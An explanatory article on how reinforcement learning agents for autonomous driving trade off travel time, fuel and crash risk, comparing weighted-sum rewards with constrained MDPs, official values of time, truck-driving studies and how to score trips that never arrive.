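# Travel time, fuel and crash risk in autonomous driving: one combined objective and one safety constraint

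## What does a driving agent optimise, and what does a constraint add?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The program, or agent, tries an action, receives a numerical score for the result, and over many attempts shifts towards actions that bring higher total scores. The method suits problems where it is easier to score behaviour than to specify the right behaviour in advance, and driving seems to be one of them.

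Scoring a self-driving car is awkward because people want it to arrive soon, burn little fuel and not crash, and improving one of these often worsens another. A designer can combine all three into a single score, or score only time and fuel and set a limit on the probability of a crash. Both designs use the same basic methods.

### One trip, step by step

Suppose an agent drives a car that has to cover 25 km. The trip, from the start until something ends it, is one episode. At short, regular intervals the agent reads the state, a description of the situation at that moment, and picks an action.

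*Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani, 2026), for example, trains an agent to drive a simulated truck on a three-lane motorway. The agent's state consists of the truck's position, speed and lane, the distance to the vehicle ahead, and the relative position and speed of every vehicle within sensor range. The agent has eight actions. Three set the time gap to the vehicle in front (1, 2 or 3 seconds), two raise or lower the desired speed by 1 metre per second, two start a lane change to the left or right, and one changes nothing. Controllers that do not learn then carry out the chosen action.

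Training produces a policy, which is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. The policy may involve chance. For example, in a given state the agent might change lanes with probability 0.3 and stay in its lane with probability 0.7.

After each action the traffic moves on, the state changes and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. The reward for one step might be a small negative amount for the time passed and the fuel burnt. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) points out that control engineers flip the sign and call the result a cost. Minimising cost is therefore the same task as maximising reward.

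The truck's episode ends when it reaches its target, collides or runs out of time. The sum of all rewards up to that point is the return. One policy will earn different returns on different days, because the traffic differs, so a learning algorithm aims at the expected return, the average over all the trips that the policy could produce:

J(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

Here π is the policy, r₁ is the reward at the first step, T is the last step of the trip and E is the average. Nobody can compute that average exactly for real traffic, but the mean over many trips driven with the policy is an unbiased estimate of it. Knox and colleagues explain that many algorithms alternate between estimating how good the current policy is and improving it.

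A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state has to contain everything relevant from the past. A car's position alone is not enough, because its next position also depends on its speed.

Many algorithms also discount future rewards, multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives two reasons: discounting keeps the return finite when the task could go on forever, and it favours reaching a goal sooner. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17.

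A discount factor γ that is too low can make a driving agent short-sighted. Murphy calculates that if a step lasts 0.1 seconds, γ = 0.95 corresponds to a horizon of about 2 seconds. Fuel burned ten seconds from now would then count for less than 1% as much as fuel burned now, and a 20-minute trip has 12,000 steps. When a task has a known time limit, γ can be 1. That suits a single trip, because a minute at the end of the drive adds as much to travel time as a minute at the beginning.

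### Four policies for the same trip

An objective is a quantity that the designer wants to make as large or as small as possible. Driving has many. Knox and colleagues list progress towards the destination, time, crashes, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and the effects on everyone outside the car. Time, fuel and crashes are enough to show the difficulty of having several objectives.

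The numbers below are invented, and chosen for easy arithmetic. They describe four policies for the same 25 km trip.

| Policy | Travel time | Fuel | Crash probability per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 20 min | 2.0 litres | 4 in 100,000 |
| Middle | 24 min | 1.6 litres | 1 in 100,000 |
| Slow | 35 min | 1.5 litres | 2 in 1,000,000 |
| Parked | never arrives | never arrives | 0 |

Fast averages 75 km/h and Slow about 43 km/h. Over a million trips, Fast would crash about 40 times, Middle 10 times, Slow twice, and Parked not at all, because it never leaves.

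The crash column is much harder to measure than the other two. A thousand test trips would be enough to estimate the travel times quite well, but even under Fast, there is about a 96% chance that none of those trips would include a crash.

No policy is best on all three measures. Fast is the quickest, Slow uses the least fuel of the policies that arrive, and Parked is the safest. Changing from Middle to Fast saves 4 minutes per trip but uses 0.4 litres more fuel and adds 30 crashes per million trips. Changing from Middle to Slow saves 0.1 litres per trip and prevents 8 crashes per million trips, but adds 11 minutes.

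Two policies are still easy to compare when one dominates the other, meaning that it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A policy that took 26 minutes and 1.7 litres, with a crash probability of 2 in 100,000, would be worse than Middle on every objective, so there would be no reason to consider it further. The policies that no other policy dominates form the Pareto front. Fast, Middle and Slow are all on it. Parked is too, whatever values we enter for its travel time and fuel, because no other policy has a crash probability of zero.

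The Pareto front narrows the choice of policies but does not select one. Any two policies can be compared as better, worse or equal when there is a single score. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that with several scores, only some pairs can be compared, and choosing a policy takes extra information about which scores matter more.

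The usual way to supply that information is a weighted sum, which multiplies each objective by a weight and adds the results. Hayes and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between a car and the underground, where the car may be faster and more comfortable but more expensive and less reliable. If that person can state their preferences as a weighted sum, ordinary single-objective methods will find the answer. The weights amount to exchange rates between objectives, commonly expressed in money. If we leave crashes aside, Fast saves 4 minutes compared with Middle but burns 0.4 litres more, so the two are equally good when a litre is worth 10 minutes. Fast is better for anyone who values a litre at less than that.

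A weighted sum can also miss a policy on the front. Still ignoring crashes, a policy that took 30 minutes and 1.58 litres would be on the front, because nothing in the table dominates it. It would beat Middle only if a litre were worth more than 300 minutes, and Slow only if a litre were worth less than 62.5 minutes. No exchange rate meets both conditions, so no weighted sum of time and fuel would select it.

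### The two problems side by side

A constraint is a condition that a policy must meet to be eligible. Unlike a weight, it does not affect the policy's score. In the table, "travel cost" is the sum of travel time and fuel in a common unit, P(crash) is the probability of a crash on one trip, and d is the crash limit, the highest P(crash) that the constraint allows.

| | One weighted sum | Constrained problem |
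|---|---|---|
| Task | Find the policy that maximises −(w₁·E[time] + w₂·E[fuel] + w₃·P(crash)) | Find the policy that minimises E[travel cost], subject to P(crash) ≤ d |
| What the designer chooses | The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ | The exchange rate between time and fuel, and the limit d |
| Effect of a lower crash probability | Always improves the score | Decides whether the policy is eligible, and nothing else |

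The standard mathematical form of the constrained problem is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Altman, 1999), the classic treatment, is not specific to driving. It considers a single controller that has several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput, and optimises one while keeping the others within bounds.

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) defines a constrained MDP as an ordinary MDP with one or more added cost functions c₁, c₂, …, each with its own threshold d₁, d₂, …. A policy is feasible if its expected total of each cost is at or below that cost's threshold. The task is to maximise expected return over the feasible policies. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) notes that removing the constraints leaves an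 ordinary MDP.

The word "cost" has two meanings here. Travel cost is what the agent minimises, so its negative is the reward. The "cost function" of the CMDP defines the constraint. For crashes, this function can be 1 at the step when a crash happens and 0 at every other step. Since a crash ends the trip, the expected total over one trip is the crash probability.

Some versions of the CMDP discount future costs and some do not. *SGPC* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, uses discounted sums and a cost limit d. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses undiscounted sums over a fixed number of steps. This suits a trip better because a crash in the last kilometre should count in full.

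Kushwaha and colleagues call the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) the prevalent formalism in safe reinforcement learning. According to Pathare and colleagues, however, most learned driving agents rely on a single reward that combines safety with comfort, energy use and other objectives.

On the invented trip, the constraint rules out some policies whatever the exchange rate between time and fuel. With the limit d at 1 in 100,000, Fast is infeasible, however much time it saves, and Middle beats Slow unless a litre of fuel is valued at more than 110 minutes. Tightening the limit to 5 in 1,000,000 also rules out Middle, which leaves Slow as the only feasible policy that arrives. Loosening it to 5 in 100,000 makes Fast feasible again, and the choice between Fast and Middle then depends on whether a litre of fuel is valued at more or less than 10 minutes.

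Once Slow and Middle are both within the limit, the constraint gives Slow no credit for being five times safer than Middle. Ray, Achiam and Amodei count this as a point in favour of constraints in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that a safety requirement generally has a saturation point, beyond which a lower number no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. That is easier to accept for a robot brushing against a marked zone on the floor than for road crashes, where Middle has eight more crashes than Slow in every million trips.

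### The policy that never leaves

Staying parked satisfies every crash limit, including d = 0, so this CMDP always has a feasible policy. In general, it can be hard to tell whether a CMDP has one.

Ranking policies by safety before anything else does not help either. Ray and colleagues rank every trained agent that breaks the constraint below every one that keeps it. With a limit of 1 crash in 100,000 trips, that rule puts Parked above Fast, although Fast crashes on only 4 trips in 100,000.

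Training can drift towards something like Parked without anyone intending it. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) describes how this can happen with simulated cars. Early in training, a car may hit other cars and road edges far more often than it reaches its goal. If each collision brings a penalty, nearly all the feedback is negative, and the algorithm lowers the probability of the actions that came before each collision, including hard acceleration. Ray and colleagues likewise warn that an agent may fail to learn anything if the penalty is too severe.

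A milder case occurred with the simulated truck. Pathare and colleagues found that, on an empty road, policies with a low cruising speed could not reach the target before time ran out. The one that used the least energy was still on the Pareto front for driver cost and energy cost, because few policies use less energy than driving slowly until time runs out.

Parked is the extreme case. It burns no fuel, spends no time on the road and never hits anything. Unless the designer assigns infinite time and fuel to trips that never arrive, or rules them out in some other way, Parked has the lowest travel cost and the lowest crash probability of the four policies. It then solves the constrained problem for every value of d, even though it leaves the passenger 25 km from the destination.

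## Why can travel time and fuel be added together?

Fast, Middle and Slow all get the passenger to the destination, so each has a definite number of minutes and litres. To add the two, a designer converts both to money:

travel cost = value of time × minutes + fuel price × litres

Suppose the passenger values a minute at 0.30 and a litre costs 2.00, in any currency.

| Policy | Time | Fuel | Travel cost |
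|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 20 × 0.30 = 6.00 | 2.0 × 2.00 = 4.00 | 10.00 |
| Middle | 24 × 0.30 = 7.20 | 1.6 × 2.00 = 3.20 | 10.40 |
| Slow | 35 × 0.30 = 10.50 | 1.5 × 2.00 = 3.00 | 13.50 |

Fast is the cheapest at these prices. Fast and Middle cost the same when a litre of fuel is worth 10 minutes. At 2.00 a litre, that values time at 0.20 a minute, or 12 an hour. If time is worth less than 12 an hour, Middle is cheaper than Fast.

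The ranking depends only on the ratio between the prices of time and fuel. Doubling both prices doubles every travel cost but doesn't change the ranking. At 0.30 per minute and 2.00 per litre, a litre of fuel costs as much as 6.7 minutes of travel time.

### What makes the sum meaningful

Travel time and fuel can be added by putting a price on each. Any two quantities can be added with made-up prices, but the total of time and fuel also corresponds to something people notice and pay for.

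Travel time and fuel use both accumulate a little at every step. Fast, for example, burns about 1.7 millilitres of fuel in each second of the trip. The agent can therefore receive a small penalty for both at every step, and without discounting, these penalties add up to exactly 10.00 over the trip. The agent gets feedback on a burst of hard acceleration within seconds.

Every completed trip also takes time and uses fuel, so the averages describe an ordinary trip. A commuter who makes 250 trips a year with Fast instead of Middle saves about 1,000 minutes and uses about 100 litres more fuel. But an average crash cost describes almost no actual trip, because nearly all trips have no crash and a few have a terrible one.

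People routinely trade small amounts of time and fuel against each other. A driver who goes slightly faster on the motorway uses more fuel to arrive sooner. When the amounts are small, the second minute saved is probably worth about as much as the first, as a constant price per minute assumes. Transport economists make the same assumption. *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026), a set of slides from the US Department of Transportation, gives the example of a railway crossing that delays 1,000 cars a day by two minutes each. With 1.52 people per car and a value of $21.80 per person-hour, the delays cost $403,155 a year. This calculation counts thirty two-minute delays the same as one hour-long delay.

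Finally, both quantities can be valued in money. Fuel has a market price. Time does not, but researchers can estimate what people would pay to save it, and governments publish values for use in deciding which roads to build. Knox and colleagues propose expressing the whole reward for autonomous driving in a financial currency.

### The official price of an hour

The $21.80 in the crossing example is the current US value for an hour of local personal travel, in 2024 dollars. USDOT's first guidance, issued in 1997, set these values as percentages of hourly income that differed by purpose, mode and distance. Caltrans (2026), California's transport department, lists higher federal values of $28.20 an hour for personal travel between cities and $37.20 for trucks and business vehicles.

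Caltrans also puts California petrol at $4.37 a gallon, or about $1.15 a litre. At that price, and with time valued at $21.80 an hour, the invented trip costs $9.58 with Fast, $10.57 with Middle and $14.45 with Slow. Fast and Middle would cost the same if time were valued at about $6.93 an hour, so Fast would still cost the least even if the official value were three times too high.

That value is per person, however, so a second passenger doubles the cost of every minute. A self-driving car on its way to pick someone up may be empty, and then Middle could be the better policy on the same road, depending on how much that person minds waiting.

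The price put on travel time can change a lot depending on which costs it includes. The UK's Department for Transport used to value an hour of a heavy truck's time at £24.36, which covered the cost of employing the driver and some wear on the vehicle. In *The Value of Road Freight Travel Time* (2025), it proposed £81.24, in the same 2022 prices, after a survey asked more than 600 businesses what they would pay for faster and more reliable journeys. The new value is higher because it includes more of the costs of a delay, such as knock-on costs for fleets and depots.

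The Department for Transport's *Forthcoming change* (2025) gives the new value as £87.00 in 2023 prices and recommends testing values 15% higher and lower. In *Roads*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Mather (2026) gave 28 May 2026 as the intended date for making the change definitive. By November, the page for the Department's *TAG data book* (2018), which holds the official values, already listed another change, to how the freight value rises over time.

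Self-driving trucks would still incur most of the cost of an hour's travel, because drivers' wages make up only about a quarter of the new British value of time for trucks.

Prices taken from company accounts can also overlap. ATRI (2026), a US trucking research institute, calculates that running a truck cost $2.336 a mile in 2025, or $1.854 without fuel. A designer who used the first figure as the agent's penalty per mile and then added fuel would count about 48 cents a mile twice. Knox and colleagues list this kind of redundancy among their warning signs for a reward function. To avoid the same kind of double counting, the Department for Transport dropped a separate hourly charge for truck depreciation when it adopted the higher value of time.

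### Driver time and electricity in a simulated truck

Trucks are a natural place to try a monetary reward because haulage firms already keep their accounts in money. *Efficient Tactical Decision Making for Trucks in Highway Traffic* (Pathare, 2026), a thesis from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, describes three successive rewards for a simulated truck.

The first rewarded speed. In *Tactical Decision Making for Autonomous Trucks by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani, 2024), the truck drove 2,200 metres among 15 cars. At each step it gained points equal to its speed divided by its maximum speed of 25 metres per second. It lost 1 point for a lane change and 10 for a collision, a near collision or leaving the road. On arrival it gained 100 points divided by its travel time.

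The speed term rewards fast driving less than it seems to. If every step lasts one second, the speeds add up to the distance, so a completed run earns 2,200/25 = 88 from this term however fast the truck drives. The incentive to drive faster comes from discounting and the arrival bonus.

The second reward used the truck's total cost of operation and charged for time directly:

reward per step = −(electricity price × electricity used) − (driver cost × time) − penalties + revenue on arrival

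Pathare found this reward harder to train with than the simple one. Adjusting the weights of the terms and dividing each cost by the distance covered in the step each improved the results significantly. Curriculum learning, which introduces the terms gradually, gave results similar to training without it.

In the third version, a 2026 study, Pathare and colleagues keep three rewards separate, all in euros: one for arriving without a collision, one for driver cost and one for energy. The driver costs €50 an hour, electricity costs €0.50 per kilowatt-hour and arrival earns €4.41. They price safety too, charging €1,000 for a collision to represent the part of an insurance claim that the truck's owner pays. They also add a rule that blocks lane changes when the gaps are too small.

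One reason a single sum was hard to tune may be that a second of driver time costs 1.4 cents, while a collision costs as much as 20 hours of driver time.

With the prices fixed, a short calculation gives the cheapest speed on an empty, flat road. Pathare and colleagues model a 44-tonne truck. Their parameters give a rolling resistance of about 2,590 newtons at any speed, and an air drag of 3.6v² newtons at v metres per second. At constant speed, then:

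cost per metre = driver cost per second / v + electricity price per joule × (2,590 + 3.6v²)

Driving faster shrinks the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest where the two effects cancel:

v³ = driver cost per second / (7.2 × electricity price per joule)

At €50 an hour for time and €0.50 per kilowatt-hour for energy, v is 24.04 metres per second, or about 87 km/h. Pathare and colleagues report the same speed and a cost of €3.68 for 3 km.

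The cube root makes the cheapest speed fairly insensitive to errors in the prices. A 15% error in the value of time changes that speed by only about 5%. Halving the driver cost lowers the cheapest speed to 19.1 metres per second. An error as large as the recent British revision would still matter, because multiplying the value of time by 3.3 raises the cheapest speed by half, to well above this truck's maximum.

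The learned policies showed a similar trade-off. On an empty road, these three reached the target in all five test runs:

| Average speed | Driver cost | Energy cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.03 m/s | €2.20 | €1.63 | €3.83 |
| 21.15 m/s | €1.98 | €1.76 | €3.74 |
| 23.03 m/s | €1.80 | €2.35 | €4.15 |

Going from the slowest to the middle speed is worthwhile because it saves about 16 seconds of driver time, worth €0.22, and uses €0.13 more electricity. Going from the middle to the highest speed saves another 13 seconds, worth €0.18, but uses €0.59 more electricity. That would be worthwhile only if the driver cost at least about €164 an hour.

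The cheapest learned policies averaged about 21 metres per second, although the formula gives an optimum of 24. At 23.03 metres per second, the formula predicts an energy cost of €1.87, but the measured cost was €2.35. Pathare and colleagues attribute the gap partly to small changes in speed, which greatly affect energy use at high speed. Acceleration probably contributes as well. Accelerating a 44-tonne truck from 20 to 23 metres per second takes about €0.39 of electricity, which is a large part of the energy cost of a 3 km run but a trivial part over 300 km. Applying these exact figures to long-distance haulage would therefore be unwise.

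In the heaviest traffic tested, the choice mattered much less, apparently because slower vehicles ahead limited what the truck could do. Among the policies under which the truck always arrived, average speeds ranged from 18.44 to 20.49 metres per second, but total costs ranged only from €3.77 to €3.81. With five runs per policy, differences that small could easily be noise.

### When minutes are not equal

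Suppose the passenger is catching a train that leaves 25 minutes after the car sets off. Middle arrives with a minute to spare. Fast arrives four minutes earlier, which the passenger spends waiting on the platform. The formula ranks Fast ahead of Middle, 10.00 to 10.40, although both policies catch the same train and Middle burns less fuel. Fast looks even worse under federal guidance, which according to Caltrans values waiting time at twice the normal rate.

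A designer can keep the sum and add a penalty for being late. The state must then include the time left before the deadline, because otherwise the agent cannot adjust its speed when time is short. Pathare mentions delivery delays as one of the time-related costs of trucking, but none of the three rewards in the thesis has a term for them.

Expected travel time also doesn't measure reliability. A policy that always takes 24 minutes has the same expected travel time as one that takes 18 minutes on half its trips and 30 on the other half, but a passenger who allows 24 minutes to catch a train would miss it on half the trips under the second policy. The Department for Transport therefore values reliability separately, using the standard deviation of travel time, which measures how widely trips vary around their average. For heavy trucks, reducing the standard deviation by 10 minutes is worth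 as much as saving 5.8 minutes of travel, or about £8.41 at the new rate. A fixed charge per minute cannot reproduce this value because the standard deviation depends on the whole set of trips.

CILT(UK) (2025), a British logistics institute, doubts that hauliers and their customers make simple trades of time against cost. It argues that they have a sophisticated understanding of what their goods and reliable delivery are worth, and that simplified values will be wrong for large parts of the market. This is a stronger objection to a single national price for time than to adding time and fuel, because a haulier who knows what an hour costs on a particular route can use that figure instead of the national one.

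When there is a deadline, it can also matter that no weighted sum selects the policy that takes 30 minutes and uses 1.58 litres. On a plot of fuel against time, this policy's point lies above the straight line between Middle and Slow, in a dent in the Pareto front. Weighted sums can find only policies on the outer edge, known as the convex hull.

Someone who cares only about averages loses nothing by missing the 30-minute policy. Using Middle on 5 trips out of 11 and Slow on the other 6 also averages 30 minutes, and it burns only 1.55 litres per trip. But a passenger who must arrive within 30 minutes every time would be late on 6 of those 11 trips. If arriving earlier has no value to that passenger, the 30-minute policy is the best of the four, because it meets the deadline and burns slightly less than Middle. No pair of fixed prices for minutes and litres will lead an algorithm to choose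 it.

### Choosing the weights after training

Prices also change after training, and an agent trained on one fixed sum would keep trading time against fuel at the old prices. If fuel rises from 2.00 to 3.00 a litre, Fast and Middle both cost 12.00, and any further rise makes Middle cheaper. The value of time changes too. In a separate *Forthcoming change* on appraisal, the Department for Transport describes raising its values of time per person by 1.5% a year in real terms, or 35% over 20 years. In US trucking, ATRI's figures imply that costs other than fuel rose 4.2% per mile in 2025, while fuel costs barely moved.

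Multi-objective reinforcement learning avoids this by keeping the rewards separate during training. In the 2026 truck study, the agent receives a description of the traffic and three weights, one for each reward, that add up to 1. Since the rewards are in euros, equal weights reproduce the original prices. Giving energy twice the weight of driver time changes the trade-off between them as much as raising the price of electricity to €1.00 per kilowatt-hour would.

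Training separately on every possible set of weights is impossible, so the algorithm estimates which weights leave the most room to improve on its existing policies and trains on those next. Each episode is equally likely to use these new weights or a set drawn from those already in use, so the agent keeps training on the earlier trade-offs. After a million training steps, Pathare and colleagues tested the agent on 500 sets of weights without retraining it.

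They also compared the method with an older one that uses a different learning algorithm. After 500,000 steps, the average weighted return over 50 test settings was −0.30 for the new method and −22.70 for the older one. Collisions, at €1,000 each, probably explain more of this gap than fuel economy does. The new method still uses weighted sums, so it too searches only for policies on the convex hull.

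Pathare and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Jia and colleagues control the speed of battery-electric trucks, balancing safety, efficiency, comfort and battery wear. The weights are learned, but the result is a single policy with a single trade-off. Liu and colleagues (2026) obtain a range of policies for trucks driving in convoy by training each policy separately. Their energy savings come from how the convoys form, and the reward for driving does not include energy.

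All of these methods assume that someone can eventually put numbers on the objectives. A passenger may find it easier to say which of two drives was better than to name a price per minute. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a method that learns from such preferences instead of a predefined reward function, and a proof that preferences can yield policies across the entire Pareto front. In tests that included simulated multi-lane highway driving, the method outperformed one that had access to the true reward function. This is surprising because preferences normally carry less information than the reward itself.

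## What are the travel time and fuel of a trip that never arrives?

All the travel costs so far are for trips that reach the destination. Suppose a car driven by Fast crashes after five minutes, having used half a litre of fuel. The time costs 1.50 and the fuel costs 1.00. If the crash ends the episode with no further cost, the trip counts as 2.50 in the average. A trip that arrives costs 10.00, so the crash appears to save 7.50.

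With 4 crashes in 100,000 trips, this lowers the average cost of Fast by only 0.0003. But a learning algorithm searches for changes that lower the cost, and crashing more often is one of them. If the car crashed after five minutes on half of its trips, the average would fall to 6.25. Crashing in the driveway would lower it further, and Parked would have the lowest cost, zero.

Knox and colleagues found a related fault in seven of nine reward functions from published research on autonomous driving. These seven scored a trip that goes well until the car crashes halfway higher than a trip on which the car never moves. Rewards for progress can have this effect, because the car that crashes collects them for half the route while the parked car collects none.

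The infinite-value fallback assigns infinite travel time and fuel to a trip that never arrives, which removes the apparent saving. Infinite time is almost literally true, since a passenger who never arrives is always still on the way. Infinite fuel is more artificial because a wreck burns nothing, although no amount of fuel would complete the trip. Infinite time alone makes the sum infinite, so any trip that arrives, however slow, has a lower sum than one that ends in a wreck or never starts.

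### What one infinite trip does to the average

The agent minimises the expected cost of a trip. For Fast, this is now:

expected cost = 0.99996 × 10.00 + 0.00004 × ∞ = ∞

The same happens to Middle and Slow, because any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinite. The objective is infinite for Parked too, so all four policies tie, even though the convention was meant to eliminate Parked. They would still tie if Slow were a thousand times safer.

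The same difficulty arises in the theory of stochastic shortest paths, which covers how to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost when actions have uncertain results. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) gives the two conditions that such problems normally have to meet. At least one policy must reach the goal with certainty from every state, and any policy that might fail must have an infinite expected cost. The second condition is the infinite-value fallback in mathematical form, and it works well when some policy is certain to succeed. If Slow never crashed, its cost would be 13.50 and the cost of the others would be infinite, so an algorithm could find Slow by minimising cost.

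Crashes break the certainty condition because they lead to dead ends, which are states from which no policy has any chance of reaching the goal. A wrecked car is in a dead end, but a parked car is not, because it could still set off even though the policy Parked never moves it. Kolobov and colleagues show that some existing search methods still work with minor changes when a policy can avoid every dead end from the starting point. No policy can guarantee avoiding them on a public road, since another driver may hit the car whatever it does.

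The failure is easy to see in the Bellman equation, which many algorithms solve by applying it over and over:

J(s) = min over a of [ C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) × J(s′) ]

Here J(s) is the lowest expected cost of getting from state s to the goal, C(s, a) is the cost of action a in state s, and T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the action leads to state s′. The sum runs over all possible next states. From a wreck, the only next state is the same wreck. If each step lasts a minute and costs 0.30, the equation for the wreck becomes J = 0.30 + J. No finite number satisfies it, and each round of the algorithm adds another 0.30 to the wreck's J.

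A programmer could easily miss the problem because crashes are so rare here. Each round adds only 0.000012 to the cost of Fast, which would be about 10.01 after a thousand rounds. Stopping there is equivalent to giving a crash a cost of about 300, which depends only on how long the program ran.

Teichteil-Königsbuch (2012), in *Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems*, gives an example in which both faults appear. An agent has four policies:

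| Policy | Probability of reaching the goal | Expected cost if the dead end is free |
|---|---|---|
| π₁ | 0.95 | 1.1 |
| π₂ | 0.95 | 2.1 |
| π₃ | 0.05 | −0.9 |
| π₄ | 0 | ∞ |

π₃ has a negative cost because its first action earns a reward. If steps in the dead end cost 0, minimising cost selects π₃, which fails 95% of the time. If each of those steps costs 1, all four policies have infinite expected cost.

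Discounting makes the sums finite again, but Teichteil-Königsbuch rejects it because the costs of failed trips still influence the choice of policy. The resulting policy may neither maximise the probability of arriving nor minimise the cost of the trips that do arrive. On the invented trip, a passenger who loses 0.30 a minute for ever loses a discounted total of 0.30/(1 − γ), which is 30 if γ is 0.99 per minute and 300 if it is 0.999. Discounting therefore gives failure a finite penalty that is unrelated to how bad the failure is.

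Crash probability needs no such convention, because it lies between 0 and 1 for every policy, including Parked, which has no travel time.

### A finite penalty and the option of giving up

One solution is to give a trip that never arrives a finite penalty D instead of an infinite one. Kolobov and colleagues illustrate this with someone who has a ticket for a concert in another city and remembers it only on the day. A private jet would almost certainly get there in time but is very expensive. A scheduled flight with a connection is much cheaper but might arrive too late. Missing the concert costs only the price of the ticket, so it makes sense to risk the scheduled flight.

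Adding a penalty D on arrival in a dead end can give a state a higher expected cost than the dead end itself, even when the goal is still within reach. Suppose D is 1,000, and the only action from some state has a cost of 10.01, a 1% chance of reaching the goal and a 99% chance of ending in a dead end. The expected cost is 10.01 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 1,000.01, compared with 1,000 for the dead end. Kolobov and colleagues show that raising D does not help, because one can always construct a state like this for the new value.

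They therefore let the agent give up. Whenever continuing would cost D or more, it pays D and stops. The Bellman equation becomes:

J(s) = min{ D, min over a of [ C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) × J(s′) ] }

The combined objective is now at most D from any state. This has the same effect as adding an action that is available everywhere, even after a crash, and that adds D to the objective and leads straight to the goal. Because this action always reaches the goal, the certainty condition holds again and standard algorithms work.

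This method doesn't control the probability of failure. Kolobov and colleagues show this with three states: a start, a goal and a dead end. One action has a cost of 3 and always reaches the goal. The other has a cost of 1 and is equally likely to reach the goal or the dead end. With D = 4, the risky action has an expected cost of 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, the same as the safe one, so an algorithm that compares only expected costs may choose either. If D is below 4, it will choose the risky action.

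A more basic problem for driving is that D penalizes not arriving, whatever the reason. Knox and colleagues compare two cars. One always stops exactly halfway, and the other completes half of its trips and never sets off on the rest. If the score is the share of the route covered, both average one half. If costs stop when the car stops, both average 5.00 at Fast's prices. Knox and colleagues say they would prefer the service that cancels half the time for their own commutes.

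Both cars have an infinite expected cost under the infinite-value fallback, so it does not distinguish them. With a finite penalty D for each failure, the car that stops halfway has a cost of 5.00 + D on every trip, and the one that cancels has an average cost of 5.00 + D/2. The average is lower only because the second car fails half as often. Each failure adds the same penalty whether the passenger never left home or is stranded 12.5 km away. Knox and colleagues suspect that a passenger is generally worst off when dropped far from both ends of the route, and they add that the purpose of the trip matters. Someone going to a pharmacy for urgent medicine loses more than someone going there for a snack.

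A crash is worse than a cancelled trip, but both receive the same penalty, D. If D is 30, a plausible penalty for a cancelled trip, a crash also adds only 30. If D is a million, the agent should drive even in an ice storm with a 50% chance of crashing, because setting off has an expected penalty of about 500,000 and staying at home has a penalty of 1,000,000. A designer can avoid this by penalizing crashes and cancellations separately, but the penalty for a crash is harder to choose than the penalty for a missed concert.

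### Arrival first, cost second

Kolobov and colleagues also consider failures for which no finite penalty seems acceptable. In their example, climbers attempting Mount Everest face some risk of death under every plan and may assign an infinite penalty to dying. Every plan then has an infinite expected cost, so expected cost can't distinguish between them. Kolobov and colleagues instead have the agent first maximise the probability of reaching the goal, then choose, among the policies that achieve this maximum, the one with the lowest average cost on the trips that arrive. Teichteil-Königsbuch arrived at the same ranking in the same year.

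The calculation follows that order. The algorithm finds the highest possible probability of reaching the goal from each state, P*(s), and discards every action that would lower it. It then minimises cost using the remaining actions, with the transition probabilities adjusted to describe successful trips only:

adjusted probability of moving from s to s′ = T(s, a, s′) × P*(s′) / P*(s)

Suppose an action is equally likely to lead to a road from which arrival is certain and a road from which it has a 50% chance. The overall chance of arriving is 75%. Of the trips that arrive, two thirds used the safe road and one third the dangerous one, so the average travel time and fuel use weight the two roads by those shares. These averages exclude failed trips, so they contain no infinite values.

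On the invented trip, this method picks Slow, whose car arrives on 99.9998% of trips, against 99.999% for Middle and 99.996% for Fast. It would still pick Slow if the drive took 35 hours, because time and fuel matter only when policies have exactly the same probability of arriving. Such ties are common in small planning puzzles, but two driving policies that behave differently will hardly ever have exactly the same crash probability, so time and fuel would almost never affect the agent's choice.

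This ranking is also not always as cautious as the Everest example suggests. Maximising the chance of reaching the top is the same as minimising the chance of death only if every expedition ends in one or the other. Climbers can also turn back or stay at home, but both count as failing to reach the goal, so under this rule they should climb even if their chance of survival were 1%. Under the same rule, the car should set off in the ice storm. Ranking the policies by crash probability instead would put Parked first, so the order of priority depends heavily on whether "failure" means a crash or any trip that does not arrive.

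Kolobov and colleagues prove that each problem has a threshold above which every finite penalty D gives the same optimal policies as the two ranked goals. In the three-state example, the threshold is 4. On the invented trip, Slow costs 3.10 more than Middle and prevents 8 crashes per million trips, so the threshold is about 390,000. Above that, a finite penalty for crashes selects Slow, as an infinite one would.

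Kolobov and colleagues know of no principled way to choose D, but say that a suitable value is usually easy to guess. In their tests on 21 problems from planning competitions, a penalty D of 500 always gave a policy that was optimal under both methods, and the finite-penalty version ran at least ten times faster. Raising D to 500 million changed the speed by a factor of at most 1.5, so a designer who wants the ranked result can choose a high value.

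Guessing the penalty is riskier when failures are rare. On the invented trip, a penalty of 500 is 50 times Fast's combined travel time and fuel, but Fast fails only 4 times in 100,000, so the penalty adds just 0.02 to its expected total. Fast would still have the lowest total, at about 10.02 against 10.40 for Middle.

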